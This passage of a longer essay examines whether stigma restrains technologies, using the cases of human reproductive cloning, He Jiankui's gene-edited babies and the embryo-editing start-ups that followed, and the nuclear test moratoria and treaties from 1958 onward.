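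The Raëlians, a religious group who believe that aliens told them to clone humans, founded a company called Clonaid about three months after the news of Dolly. The US Food and Drug Administration stopped work at its laboratory in Nitro, West Virginia, and Clonaid moved to the Bahamas. On 27 December 2002 it announced that a cloned girl named Eve had been born the day before. By 2004 it claimed 14 cloned children. Clonaid never let outsiders test any of the children, citing the families' privacy, and few people believe its claims.

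These people evidently did not mind being condemned, and some may have enjoyed the attention. But they had little chance of success, since nobody had yet cloned a human embryo. Mitalipov, who could do it, never tried to start a pregnancy with one. This is roughly what one would expect if stigma works mainly by threatening careers. But a competent scientist would also have known the failure rates well, and might have held back for that reason alone.

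Greely is puzzled that the announcements stopped. After 2013 a would-be cloner could point to a proven method for making cloned human embryos, yet nobody came forward. Greely wonders whether cloning had gone out of fashion. He also suggests that China's imprisonment of He Jiankui, who had edited the genes of human embryos that became babies, may have scared off imitators. But the prison sentence came at the end of 2019, too late to explain most of the silence.

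### Cloned bodies and organs

The idea returned in a different form on 30 March 2026, when MIT Technology Review reported that a startup, R3 Bio, had pitched brainless human clones as new bodies for people who want to live forever. R3 Bio later complained of "sensational" coverage and said that it worked only with microscopic structures in cell culture, not live primates. Improbable Research's *How to Not Say No, Corporately* (2026) points out that the company did not say whether the coverage was accurate.

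A week before that report, Wired's *A Billionaire-Backed Startup Wants to Grow ‘Organ Sacks’ to Replace Animal Testing* (2026) quoted Greely on living bodies without brains. He thought most people would accept that such a body could not feel pain, but he expected a strong "yuck factor", depending on how the bodies looked and behaved. He also thought it quite possible that none of this would ever work.

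The entrepreneur Bryan Johnson was much less shy, announcing in July 2026 that he had cloned himself "as a newborn" and might grow organs for transplant. In *Bryan Johnson Says He's Cloned Himself "As a Newborn"*, Landymore (2026) explains that Johnson had only had some of his adult cells turned into stem cells by the method of the 2000s. Johnson conceded that the idea might scare some people. Evidently a man who wants publicity can boast of cloning when the result stays in a dish, even though a company linked to whole bodies avoids the subject.

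Replacement organs would also weaken the low-demand explanation, because far more people need an organ than want a genetic copy as a child. A body without a brain would avoid the worry about a clone's identity and might avoid the worry about its suffering. The remaining objection would be close to the bare repugnance that Kass defended. Existing rules might not settle whether making such a body is allowed. It is debatable whether a body that never had a brain is "a human being" in the sense of the Council of Europe's protocol. Langlois notes that most national laws refer to nuclear transfer, so they may not cover a body made by a newer method.

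### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Bioethicists had argued over human cloning since the 1970s, and governments condemned it as soon as Dolly the sheep made it plausible. This left almost no period before the condemnation that could show how many people wanted it, though other evidence could still help estimate demand.

Fertility clinics could report how often patients have asked for cloning. If almost nobody asked, even in the excitement after 1997, there was little demand for stigma to suppress, although some people may have been too ashamed to ask. Anonymous surveys could avoid this problem by asking would-be parents whether they would use cloning if it were as safe as IVF, and then whether they would still use it if their friends knew. A large gap between the answers would indicate stigma. Historians could ask the laboratories that made cloned human embryos after 2013 whether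 anyone offered them money to attempt a pregnancy and, if so, why they refused.

A safe method would be the best test of whether moral rejection or low demand explains the absence of human reproductive cloning. If cloning in monkeys became as reliable as IVF and still nobody asked for a cloned child, low demand would be the better explanation. If people asked and clinics refused, the restraint would have to come from a norm against cloning itself. If clinics agreed, that would show the moral objection had been mostly about safety.

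## Gene-edited babies: what happened after the norm was broken

Gene editing can show what happens to a norm against a medical technique after somebody defies it, which cloning cannot, because nobody is known to have tried to bring a human clone to birth. In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had altered when they were embryos. Most of the expert bodies that had considered such births opposed them, at least for the time being.

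### Editing patients and editing embryos

CRISPR, the tool He Jiankui used, comes from a bacterial defence system. A guide molecule finds a matching stretch of DNA, an enzyme cuts it, and the cell's repairs disable or change the gene. Jennifer Doudna's laboratory at Berkeley showed in 2012 that CRISPR could be used as a general editing tool.

In somatic editing, doctors edit a patient's cells other than eggs and sperm, so the patient's children don't inherit the changes. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the first CRISPR treatment, for sickle cell disease, in December 2023. The Irish Times' *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (2026) describes a baby with a potentially lethal genetic disorder who was cured in 2025 with editing molecules made for that child alone.

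Germline editing changes eggs, sperm, the cells they come from, or early embryos. If an edited embryo becomes a child, the change can be present in every cell and pass to later generations. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025) uses "germline editing" only for work that stays in the laboratory, and "heritable editing" for placing an edited embryo in a womb to start a pregnancy.

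Embryo editing can go wrong in two main ways. The tool may cut DNA in the wrong place, or it may change only some of the embryo's cells. Both errors can also harm patients who have only their non-reproductive cells edited, but those patients can weigh the risk and consent to it, while a future child and that child's descendants cannot.

### The norm before 2018

In December 2015 the national academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit on human gene editing in Washington. The organizers' closing statement, the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), called for intensive laboratory research but said that clinical use of germline editing would be irresponsible until scientists had resolved the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus" in favour. It also called for the question to be revisited regularly. The norm was therefore milder than a taboo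 from the start, because it came with conditions for lifting it and was open to further discussion.

As with cloning, most of the rules allowed laboratory work but not implantation. The laboratory work was still contentious. Earlier in 2015, Huang Junjiu's team at Sun Yat-sen University had edited human embryos for the first time, using embryos that could not have developed into babies. According to Zou and colleagues, *Nature* and *Science* both rejected the team's paper, and most Western scientists disapproved of the research.

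Expert opinion then softened slightly. In 2017 a committee of the US national academies concluded that trials of heritable editing "might be permitted" under strict criteria, which it admitted were "necessarily vague". *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?*, a review of declarations on the subject, found that few other groups went so far and that most opposed heritable editing for the time being.

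Many countries already had rules on heritable editing. In a survey of 39 countries cited in *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies*, 25 banned the practice by law and four, including China, banned it through guidelines, which are harder to enforce. Nine were ambiguous, and the United States restricted the practice without banning it. Under a 2002 Australian law, a researcher who makes a heritable change can go to prison for up to 15 years, according to The Conversation's *Experts call for halt to CRISPR editing*. China's 2003 guidelines prohibited clinical trials of heritable editing but set no specific penalty.

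### The experiment in Shenzhen

He Jiankui had trained in the United States and ran a laboratory at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen and a DNA-sequencing company. *The untold story of the 'circle of trust'* (Cohen, 2019) gives the fullest account of his experiment. Starting in June 2017, his team enrolled eight couples in which the husband had HIV and edited their embryos to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to infect immune cells.

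The couples did not need gene editing to have healthy children, because fertility clinics can wash HIV from sperm. The editing was supposed to protect the children from catching HIV later in life, which mattered to couples who had suffered discrimination. But people can avoid HIV in other ways, and losing CCR5 may make some infections, such as West Nile virus, more dangerous.

The application for ethical approval, dated March 2017, compared the project's importance with that of IVF, whose inventor had won a Nobel Prize. Two women became pregnant and had three babies between them, including twins born in October 2018. On 26 November, the day before a second international summit opened in Hong Kong, MIT Technology Review revealed the project after a reporter found it in a Chinese register of clinical trials.

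Two days later He Jiankui told the summit that one of the twins had the edit in only one of her two copies of the gene, so it would not protect her from HIV. He also revealed the second pregnancy.

### The people who knew

About sixty people outside the study knew or suspected something about the project before the news broke, according to Ryan Ferrell, He Jiankui's publicist. Several of them objected. Matthew Porteus, a Stanford paediatrician who had helped write the 2017 report, spent at least half an hour telling He Jiankui why the plan was wrong. Porteus left assuming he had persuaded him, but the team had already transferred an edited embryo, without success.

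Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised He Jiankui's company, wrote that the experiment met no real medical need and was "risking the health of the child you are editing". When he learned of the pregnancy, Mello asked not to be kept informed. *American Nobel Laureate Knew About Chinese Scientist Gene-Editing Babies* (Choi and Marchione, 2019) reports that he still remained an adviser to the company. Stephen Quake, He Jiankui's former supervisor at Stanford, had advised against the experiment but replied to the same news with "Wow, that's quite an achievement!"

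None of these scientists made the plan public. Kofler (2019), in *Why were scientists silent over gene-edited babies?*, writes that those who later spoke about it said they had felt uneasy, and defended their silence partly by saying they had been unsure of He Jiankui's intentions. They also had no obvious international body to tell. After the scandal, *Nature* proposed a way for scientists to flag dangerous research, and a 2021 World Health Organization (WHO) framework included confidential reporting of malpractice.

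Their silence exposes a weakness in the idea that stigma enforces itself. In the account of moral backlash discussed earlier, ordinary people report violators, so a ban needs little surveillance. Here, the people best placed to report the violation were colleagues, former teachers and business contacts, and they kept their disapproval private. The stigma against making gene-edited babies hardly extended to people who knew about the plan and kept quiet.

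He Jiankui clearly understood that others would condemn the work. At a small meeting in California in January 2017, he said that making gene-edited people before solving the safety problems would be "extremely irresponsible behavior". He applied for ethical approval five weeks later. He kept the project separate from his sequencing company because, Ferrell says, he thought the project would hurt the business. But he also expected fame. He planned a publicity campaign and asked an American consultant to find investors for a new company specializing in "genetic medical tourism", and the consultant found several who were willing to listen.

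### Punishment and new laws

Critics condemned He Jiankui's experiment within hours, and more than 100 Chinese scientists signed a declaration calling it "crazy". His university said it had known nothing about the work, and its biology department found that he had "seriously violated academic ethics". The hospital named on the ethical approval said that someone had probably forged the signatures. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Could anyone have stopped gene-edited babies experiment?* (2018) reported that on 29 November the Chinese government ordered the team to stop work.

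On 30 December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019) reports that one colleague received two years and another a suspended sentence of 18 months. All three pleaded guilty to practising medicine illegally, as none of them had a doctor's licence. They could not be charged with making gene-edited babies because China had no such crime.

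The birth of gene-edited babies led China to strengthen its law on both embryo editing and cloning. In May 2020 it added an article on research with human genes and embryos to its Civil Code, and in December it amended its criminal law to prohibit implanting edited or cloned human embryos.

Other people faced few consequences. Stanford cleared Quake, Porteus and the bioethicist William Hurlbut, who had all known of the plan, but did not publish details of its review. Michael Deem, He Jiankui's doctoral supervisor at Rice University in Houston, attended a meeting at which couples gave their consent, and has since left Rice. Williams notes in *The US Scientists Who Knew About CRISPRed Babies* that Deem, through lawyers, denies having received data on the children during the trial.

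It is also unclear what Chinese officials knew. He Jiankui wrote in a text message that he had discussed the timing of the announcement with a local deputy mayor, who did not answer Cohen's enquiries. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who defended parts of the experiment, thinks the government must have known everything. The court proceedings did not settle the question. MIT Technology Review's *Why the paper on the CRISPR babies stayed secret for so long* (2019) reports that Chinese censors restricted online discussion of the twins.

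### Did the norm fail?

The births show that the norm did not deter He Jiankui. He knew about the objections, heard them again from people he respected, and went ahead. The experiment also required embryologists, medical staff and others, and enough of them agreed to take part.

One explanation is that the norm was not clear enough to stop He Jiankui. Alta Charo, a bioethicist at the University of Wisconsin, asked him in Hong Kong whether he understood the principles in the 2017 report and a similar British report from 2018. "I absolutely feel like I complied with all the criteria," he said. Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of biomedicine and William Hurlbut's son, thinks scientific leaders contributed to the affair by failing to set a clear enough limit. Several of the 2017 report's contributors reject this because He Jiankui had ignored their conditions. Charo doubts that a call for a moratorium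 would have stopped him either.

Charo is probably right that a moratorium would not have stopped He Jiankui, who wanted to be first and had already disregarded clearer warnings in private. But it might have affected the people around him. A friend who hears of a plan to break a moratorium has less to think about than one who hears that a plan meets an expert committee's criteria and has to judge those criteria.

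The case for the norm rests on what happened after it was broken. He Jiankui lost his university post and the leadership of his company, and he was imprisoned. He defended himself by claiming to have met the accepted conditions, without disputing that there should be conditions. Nobody has announced the birth of another gene-edited baby. The Russian scientist Denis Rebrikov proposed editing embryos to prevent inherited deafness, but he had not obtained official approval or gone ahead when Zou and colleagues were writing.

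One might also have expected more than one breach. Sandberg's survey of bans suggests that they fail when people can do the work in small, cheap places that are hard to monitor. Embryo editing fits that description fairly well, since it needs an IVF laboratory and materials that many biologists already use. Yet He Jiankui is the only person known to have tried to make gene-edited babies since 2012. Others may have tried without being discovered, and his own project might have stayed secret for longer if he had not listed it in a public register.

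Low demand explains part of this restraint too. Many couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can have a clinic test their IVF embryos and choose a healthy one. David Barrett, chief executive of the American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy, says there is "no compelling medical need" for heritable editing. But demand was higher than for cloning. Eight couples volunteered for a risky procedure they did not need, and investors were willing to hear about it. Stigma and the fear of punishment therefore probably explain more of the restraint here than they do for cloning.

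### A moratorium or a path to responsible use

The scandal divided scientists who agreed that He Jiankui had done wrong. At the end of the Hong Kong summit, three days after the world learned of the twins, the organizers refused to call for a ban. The National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) called the risks too great for clinical trials "at this time", but said it was time to define a "rigorous, responsible translational pathway" towards them.

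In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries responded by calling in *Nature* for a global moratorium. The group included Eric Lander, Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, all prominent in gene editing. They wanted governments to pledge voluntarily not to allow any heritable editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could permit a particular use if it gave public notice, consulted other countries, showed that the use was justified and had broad support at home. Laboratory research could continue throughout.

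*New call to ban gene-edited babies divides biologists* (Cohen, 2019) records the reaction to the proposal. Francis Collins, director of the US National Institutes of Health, endorsed it. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate who had co-chaired the Hong Kong summit, had called such a ban "draconian" even after the births. He agreed that editing was unsafe for now but saw no need for a moratorium. Helen O'Neill, a geneticist at University College London, said that national laws already amounted to a ban and worried that the word "moratorium" could threaten research funding. Jin-Soo Kim, a gene-editing researcher in Seoul, thought punishing He Jiankui would do more good.

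Lander accepted that a moratorium already existed in practice and wanted scientists to admit it. He said no one could jail a country for breaking a voluntary pledge, but others could "enforce by international opprobrium". He was proposing to use stigma deliberately against governments.

Supporters and opponents of a moratorium disagreed less than their language implied. Both opposed heritable editing for the time being, supported laboratory research, and expected that some uses might become acceptable. They differed over who should have to act before anyone could go ahead. Under a moratorium, a government would have to make a public case for an exception. Under the other approach, experts would define the technical standard in advance, and a researcher who met it could ask for permission. This gives researchers a target, and He Jiankui had believed, or at least claimed, that he had met it.

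Official bodies have mostly followed the second approach. Governments never adopted the five-year pledge. *Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020), the report of a commission set up by the US National Academies and Britain's Royal Society, describes the oversight a country would need before allowing any clinical use. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research moved heritable editing from its "prohibited" category to "currently not permitted". China's guidelines of July 2024 call any clinical research on heritable editing irresponsible, but list the conditions under which the government might consider it. Zou and colleagues think the guidelines' tone is more supportive of innovation than earlier Chinese policy, and say that South Africa's 2024 guidelines are more encouraging than those of other countries.

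The moratorium's supporters got much of what they wanted, because no country has allowed the birth of a gene-edited baby. But most expert bodies now apply a rule of "not yet", so the stigma depends on conditions that technical progress can change. The international system that was supposed to judge those conditions is also weak. *Navigating the human gene editing scene* describes governance as fragmented and largely voluntary. It notes that the WHO's framework called for a review within three years, but that none had appeared by the end of 2025.

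### What national rules prohibit

*Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, by Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues (2020), is the fullest survey of national policies. They looked at 106 countries, just over half of the world's total, and found relevant policy documents in 96. The Center for Genetics and Society gives the results in *New research shows that heritable genome editing is prohibited in most countries*.

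| Policy | Heritable editing | Germline editing in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 70 countries | 19 countries |
| Prohibited, with possible exceptions | 5 | 4 |
| Explicitly permitted | 0 | 11 |
| Unclear rules or none | 31 | 72 |

The Center for Genetics and Society, an advocacy group that employs two of the researchers, concluded that a global agreement could be within reach. But the right-hand column of the table shows the same disagreement over embryo research that blocked the cloning treaty.

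The survey is also limited as evidence of stigma. It counts guidelines and treaties as well as laws, so some of the 70 prohibitions carry no penalties. Replying to a critic in *Response to Levrier re*, Darnovsky, Hasson and Krahn (2021) explained that they had classified what the texts said and had not tried to predict how courts or legislatures would act. Many of the rules also predate CRISPR, when nobody had to give anything up to obey them.

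### The call for a ten-year halt

In May 2025 three organizations that represent researchers and companies working on cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year global moratorium on heritable editing. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025) says that heritable editing is unsafe and lacks the necessary legal and ethical groundwork. It calls for stronger laws and asks institutions to deny unauthorized researchers academic and financial rewards and restrict their access to equipment and materials. Stigma is supposed to hold back a field in a similar way, but these penalties would be written policy.

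The three bodies also had an interest in the outcome. The alliance represents more than 400 members, and the declaration warns that premature heritable editing could damage the credibility of all genetic medicine. Companies that edit patients' cells have good reason to keep the public from confusing their work with designer babies. A norm backed by such interests may last longer than one that depends on bioethicists, but its defenders could change their minds if heritable editing became respectable and profitable.

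In November 2025 the same organizations restated their position in response to new companies that wanted to edit embryos. ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) asks regulators, funders and journals to "deny legitimacy and recognition" to anyone who pursues heritable editing outside established rules. It also urges governments to prevent medical tourism.

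### The embryo-editing companies

At least four companies have taken up embryo editing. Bootstrap Bio, a Californian start-up, was raising money in June 2025 for embryo editing that would eliminate inherited diseases or enhance desirable traits, according to Bloomberg's *'Superbabies' Startup Seeks Funds for Controversial Gene Editing Push* (2025). That August the entrepreneur Cathy Tie unveiled Manhattan Project, which NPR (2025) described as the first company to announce that it planned to make gene-edited babies. Tie told NPR that the company wanted to do this "in the light, with transparency and with good intentions".

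Preventive, based in San Francisco, followed in October 2025 with about $30 million. According to The Independent, its backers are Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI; his husband, Oliver Mulherin; and Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Preventive's founder, Lucas Harrington, earned his doctorate in Doudna's laboratory. He argues that correcting a few cells in an embryo is easier than repairing the damage in a sick adult.

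The Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive had considered the United Arab Emirates as a place to run tests. The reporter Katherine Long told KQED that executives had privately spoken of a couple with a genetic disease interested in taking part. Harrington called this inaccurate and said the company would not bring a baby to term before doing enough preclinical research.

In March 2026 Tie closed the first company and started another, Origin Genomics. She had become widely known in biotechnology the year before, when she announced an apparent marriage to He Jiankui and then their separation (Cross 2026, *Embryo editing entrepreneur Cathy Tie closes one startup and begins another*). He Jiankui left prison in 2022 and returned to research in Beijing. In 2023 he proposed editing human embryos again, this time only in the laboratory, to study a mutation that may protect against Alzheimer's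 disease.

Undark (2026) reports that starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo is still illegal in the United States, and Viterbi Conversations in Ethics' *Build-A-Baby* notes that the FDA cannot review a trial. Some observers told NPR that the Trump administration might relax the rules because it dislikes regulation and supports IVF, but it has not done so. Tie hopes to use state "Right to Try" laws, which let some seriously ill patients take treatments the FDA has not approved, though it is hard to see how an embryo that has not been implanted would qualify as a seriously ill patient. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and "Frankenstein's" Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* (2026) calls this plan an end-run around federal prohibitions.

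These companies weaken the prediction that stigma drives away money and talent. Well-known investors have publicly backed embryo editing, and a scientist with distinguished training has staked a career on it. Preventive and Tie's company also announced their aims themselves, unlike R3 Bio, the start-up linked to brainless clones. But the law still affects what they do. Preventive has looked into working abroad, and both companies present themselves as careful researchers who must first show that the technique is safe.

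### A narrower stigma

The stigma against producing an edited baby has largely held. No country explicitly permits it, and nobody else is known to have done it since He Jiankui. China has tightened its laws. Stanford's Hank Greely still speaks of embryo-editing start-ups much as people spoke of He. In NPR's *The tech behind genetically modified babies is getting a reboot* (2025), he says that when a company moves fast in reproduction, "the things you are breaking are babies".

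Laboratory editing of embryos, by contrast, has lost most of its stigma. Researchers published more than ten papers on the subject in the five years after Huang's experiment, and Zou and colleagues write that the ethical controversy has gone in many countries. In June 2026 scientists reported altering single-cell human embryos by base editing, a newer method that changes individual letters of DNA and is often more accurate than ordinary CRISPR. The experts quoted in *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, 2026) worried mainly about where the work might lead.

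The reluctance to discuss edited births is fading too. In April 2026 the Hastings Center, a leading bioethics institute, hosted a public debate between Tie and the Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen. People do not usually invite advocates of an act they consider taboo to argue for it. The Center for Genetics and Society asked whether such events were normalizing the practice, though debate can also strengthen a norm by reminding people of the reasons for it.

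As with cloning, the remaining stigma depends heavily on safety. The base-editing experiments fixed some mutations and created others, so embryo editing is still too unreliable for the clinic. If researchers solve that problem, the argument for heritable editing will get stronger, partly because somatic treatment is succeeding. A growing number of people treated for genetic diseases can still pass their mutations to their children, according to KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality*.

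Origin Genomics is trying to remove the safety objection. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reported in September that the company was testing its technology on cells in New York. A convincing result would meet the first of the two conditions set in 2015. The second was broad societal consensus, and neither the scientists who proposed a moratorium nor those who preferred a path to clinical use have settled how to measure it.

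## Nuclear tests and biological weapons: restraint between rival states

A country that bans cloning loses little if its neighbour allows it. Weapons are harder to give up, so if Dafoe's argument about competition is right, stigma should fail there first. Nuclear tests and biological weapons are good cases for checking this, because the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limits on both in the middle of the Cold War. Each could detect most of the other's nuclear explosions but could not see inside the other's biological laboratories.

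### What a test explosion adds

A country can build a simple nuclear weapon without testing it. The United States had never tested the type of bomb it dropped on Hiroshima, and South Africa built six bombs without a test explosion. Tests matter more for smaller or more powerful designs, because a state needs to know whether they work before it puts warheads on missiles. Tests also show whether a warhead is safe in an accident and how other equipment stands up to a nuclear blast.

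How much a state learns from a nuclear test depends on the size of the explosion. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) summarizes a 2012 report by the US National Academies. Explosions equivalent to less than 100 tons of TNT are useful mainly for safety checks and for developing simple low-yield weapons. Those between 100 and 1,000 tons could help designers improve their weapons and prove compact ones. The Hiroshima bomb, by comparison, was equivalent to about 15,000 tons. A test ban therefore does more to stop states from improving their weapons than to stop a newcomer from making a crude first one.

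### Fallout and the moratorium of 1958

The worldwide campaign against testing grew out of an accident. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded its largest bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The blast was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers expected, and fallout landed on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. One of its 23 crew members died that September. Within weeks of the test, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill" on testing. Some 30 million Japanese signed petitions against hydrogen bombs.

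The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain all stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958. The Soviet Union announced a halt in March, just after finishing a series of tests. The United States and Britain completed their own series and joined on 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban opened in Geneva. The Soviet Union set off two more bombs in the first days of November before it stopped too. The halt involved no signed agreement and no inspections. The three countries had hurried to collect data first, and the United States carried out 77 tests in 1958, more than twice as many as the year before.

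The halt in testing lasted nearly three years. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared the United States free to test again but promised to give notice. France, which had never joined, tested its first bomb in February 1960. On 30 August 1961, during the crisis over Berlin, the Soviet government announced that it would resume. It set off more than fifty bombs in about two months, including the most powerful one ever exploded. The United States resumed within two weeks of the first of these Soviet tests. In 1962 governments carried out 178 tests, more than in any other year.

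Neither superpower is known to have secretly tested a weapon during the halt. American scientists at Los Alamos ran experiments far too small for anyone to detect, which Eisenhower's administration decided were not tests. The moratorium ended by an open decision, which better monitoring could not have prevented. But the Soviet Union must have spent months preparing its tests while its diplomats were still negotiating. President John F. Kennedy said in March 1962 that Americans had learned "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium".

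Condemnation did the Soviet Union little harm. The leaders of non-aligned countries, who had campaigned hardest against testing, opened a summit in Belgrade on the day the Soviet tests began. They called for an end to testing but did not condemn the Soviet Union by name.

### The treaty of 1963

After the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev both wanted a test ban. They couldn't agree on a complete one because the Americans wanted seven inspections a year to check suspicious tremors and Khrushchev would allow only three. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain instead banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect violations without on-site inspections, but they continued testing underground.

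*30 years later* (2026), by IPPNW, an international movement of doctors against nuclear weapons, credits protests about health and the environment with bringing about the treaty. It adds that the nuclear states kept testing underground to develop new weapons. The United States carried out about two-thirds of all its tests after signing. The protests dwindled once the treaty had removed the fallout. Most people had objected more to radioactive milk and rain than to the development of bombs.

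That narrower stigma affected even a state that had not signed. France went on testing in the atmosphere over Polynesia. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand took it to the International Court of Justice, and New Zealand sent a frigate to the test zone. France moved its tests underground after 1974. China, which had not signed either, tested in the atmosphere until 1980.

A 1974 treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but according to Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*, the US Senate had still not approved it during Ronald Reagan's presidency because of disputes over Soviet compliance. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists each measured an explosion at the other country's test site, and the Senate approved the treaty in 1990.

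### How the big testers stopped

Protest returned in the late 1980s, this time near the test sites. In Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union had carried out most of its tests, a mass movement formed in 1989 after radioactive gas leaked from an underground explosion. The authorities cancelled several tests, and Kazakhstan closed the site in August 1991. President Mikhail Gorbachev declared a moratorium that October.

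The US Congress followed in 1992 with a law that halted American tests for nine months, allowed a few more after that, and banned them after September 1996 unless another country tested. President George H. W. Bush signed it reluctantly. His successor, Bill Clinton, extended the halt, and the United States has not tested since September 1992. Britain, which tested at the American site in Nevada, had to stop too.

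France also halted testing in 1992, but President Jacques Chirac resumed it in September 1995. Protesters rioted in Tahiti, shoppers in several countries boycotted French wine, and Australia recalled its ambassador. France stopped after six of eight planned tests, then dismantled its Pacific site. The outcry made testing more politically damaging, but France still collected most of the data it wanted. China carried out its last tests while diplomats in Geneva were drafting a ban.

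The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion". The Geneva conference worked by consensus, which allowed India to block the text, so Australia took it to the UN General Assembly. The Assembly adopted it on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3, with India, Bhutan and Libya against. According to IPPNW, the main argument for accepting the draft despite its weaknesses was that campaigners could use a legal norm to stigmatize testing.

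The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty comes into force only when 44 named states with nuclear reactors have ratified it. By September 2026, 188 countries had signed and 179 had ratified, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. CTBTO's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026) notes that the latest ratification, Tonga's in July, completed the treaty's coverage of a region that had suffered much of the testing. But Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) points out that nine of the 44 required ratifications are still missing. Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying, and the other six states have tested nuclear weapons.

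| State | Tests | Last acknowledged test | Position on the 1996 treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,030 | 1992 | Signed; Senate refused ratification in 1999 |
| Soviet Union / Russia | 715 | 1990 | Ratified in 2000, withdrew ratification in 2023 |
| France | 210 | 1996 | Ratified in 1998 |
| Britain | 45 | 1991 | Ratified in 1998 |
| China | 45 | 1996 | Signed, not ratified |
| North Korea | 6 | 2017 | Not signed |
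| India | 3 | 1998 | Not signed |
| Pakistan | 2 | 1998 | Not signed |

These counts treat devices exploded together as one test. The nine states missing from the list of ratifications include every nuclear-armed state except France and Britain, yet testing has stopped far more widely than that list suggests.

### Countries that tested after 1996

India first tested a nuclear device in 1974 and called the explosion peaceful. In May 1998 it set off five devices in two tests and declared itself a nuclear power. Pakistan answered with two tests at the end of the month, despite repeated telephone calls from Clinton to its prime minister. The UN Security Council unanimously condemned both countries, and the United States and Japan imposed economic sanctions.

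The United States lifted most of its sanctions on India and Pakistan in September 2001, when it needed Pakistan's help against the Taliban in Afghanistan, and in 2008 the countries that export nuclear technology agreed to trade with India again. Yet neither India nor Pakistan has tested since 1998. K. Santhanam, a scientist involved in India's 1998 tests, said in 2009 that its hydrogen bomb had not worked properly, which would be a technical reason to test again, but the government rejected his claim. Another test would put India's nuclear trade at risk. That is probably a stronger deterrent than disapproval, although if other states cut off the trade, it would be because they disapprove of testing.

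North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. The Security Council, with the votes of China and Russia, repeatedly tightened its sanctions until they covered most of the country's exports. North Korea kept testing until it had demonstrated a very powerful bomb, and its leaders celebrated the results. Other countries could detect every test, but detection does little to restrain a government that is proud of tests others condemn.

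### Weapons work without explosions

According to IPPNW, critics objected during the 1996 negotiations that the treaty would let states keep testing by other means. In subcritical experiments, scientists shock plutonium with explosives without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. States can also run computer simulations that use data from past tests. The United States carried out its first subcritical experiment under the new rules in 1997, within a year of signing the treaty.

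These methods have become more ambitious. nuclear-news' *America Leans on Fusion Breakthroughs to Turbocharge Its Nuclear Weapon Arsenal* (2026), reposted from the Wall Street Journal, describes a fusion plant that a startup is building in Albuquerque. The plant will expose weapon parts to the stresses of a nuclear blast and help verify new designs without explosive tests. The Trump administration has also reversed an earlier policy against pursuing new warheads. China has roughly doubled its arsenal since 2020 without acknowledging a test.

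The Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026), a joint statement by several campaigning groups, argues that the "nuclear testing taboo" still impedes new and more advanced designs. That is plausible for designs that differ radically from anything a state has already tried. But simulation will probably let designers do more and more without an explosion, which will make the norm easier to keep and less of a restraint on development.

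### Stigma, detection or a lead

The halt might reflect the interests of those who had tested most. Simulations are only as accurate as the data behind them, and the United States has data from more than a thousand explosions. IPPNW records the complaint that the 1996 treaty cemented the existing differences between the nuclear powers. Losey (2025), in *Experts*, reports American experts' view that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would do the same and get a chance to catch up.

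The idea that states stop testing to protect a lead fits the American moratorium better than it fits the others. China stopped after 45 tests, and India and Pakistan stopped after a handful. The US Senate didn't see the test ban treaty as a way to protect a lead either. Republican senators defeated it, arguing that it would handicap the modernization of the American arsenal while adversaries cheated. The United States kept to the ban anyway.

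Robert Floyd, who heads the organization that monitors the treaty, instead attributes the norm to verification. In *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd* (2026), he contrasts more than 2,000 explosions in the fifty years before the treaty, or one every nine days, with fewer than a dozen announced since. More than 300 monitoring facilities search for vibrations, sounds and radioactive traces. The network can detect an explosion equivalent to about 500 tons of TNT anywhere, which is 2 to 3 percent of the size of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombs.

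Floyd has a reason to favor his own network, which did not exist when the major testing states stopped testing. National seismic stations could already detect large tests, but the new network made it harder to resume testing secretly. A state that wants to hide a test now has to keep it so small that the results are of relatively little use. But detection restrains a state only if other governments object to the test and the state cares about their objections.

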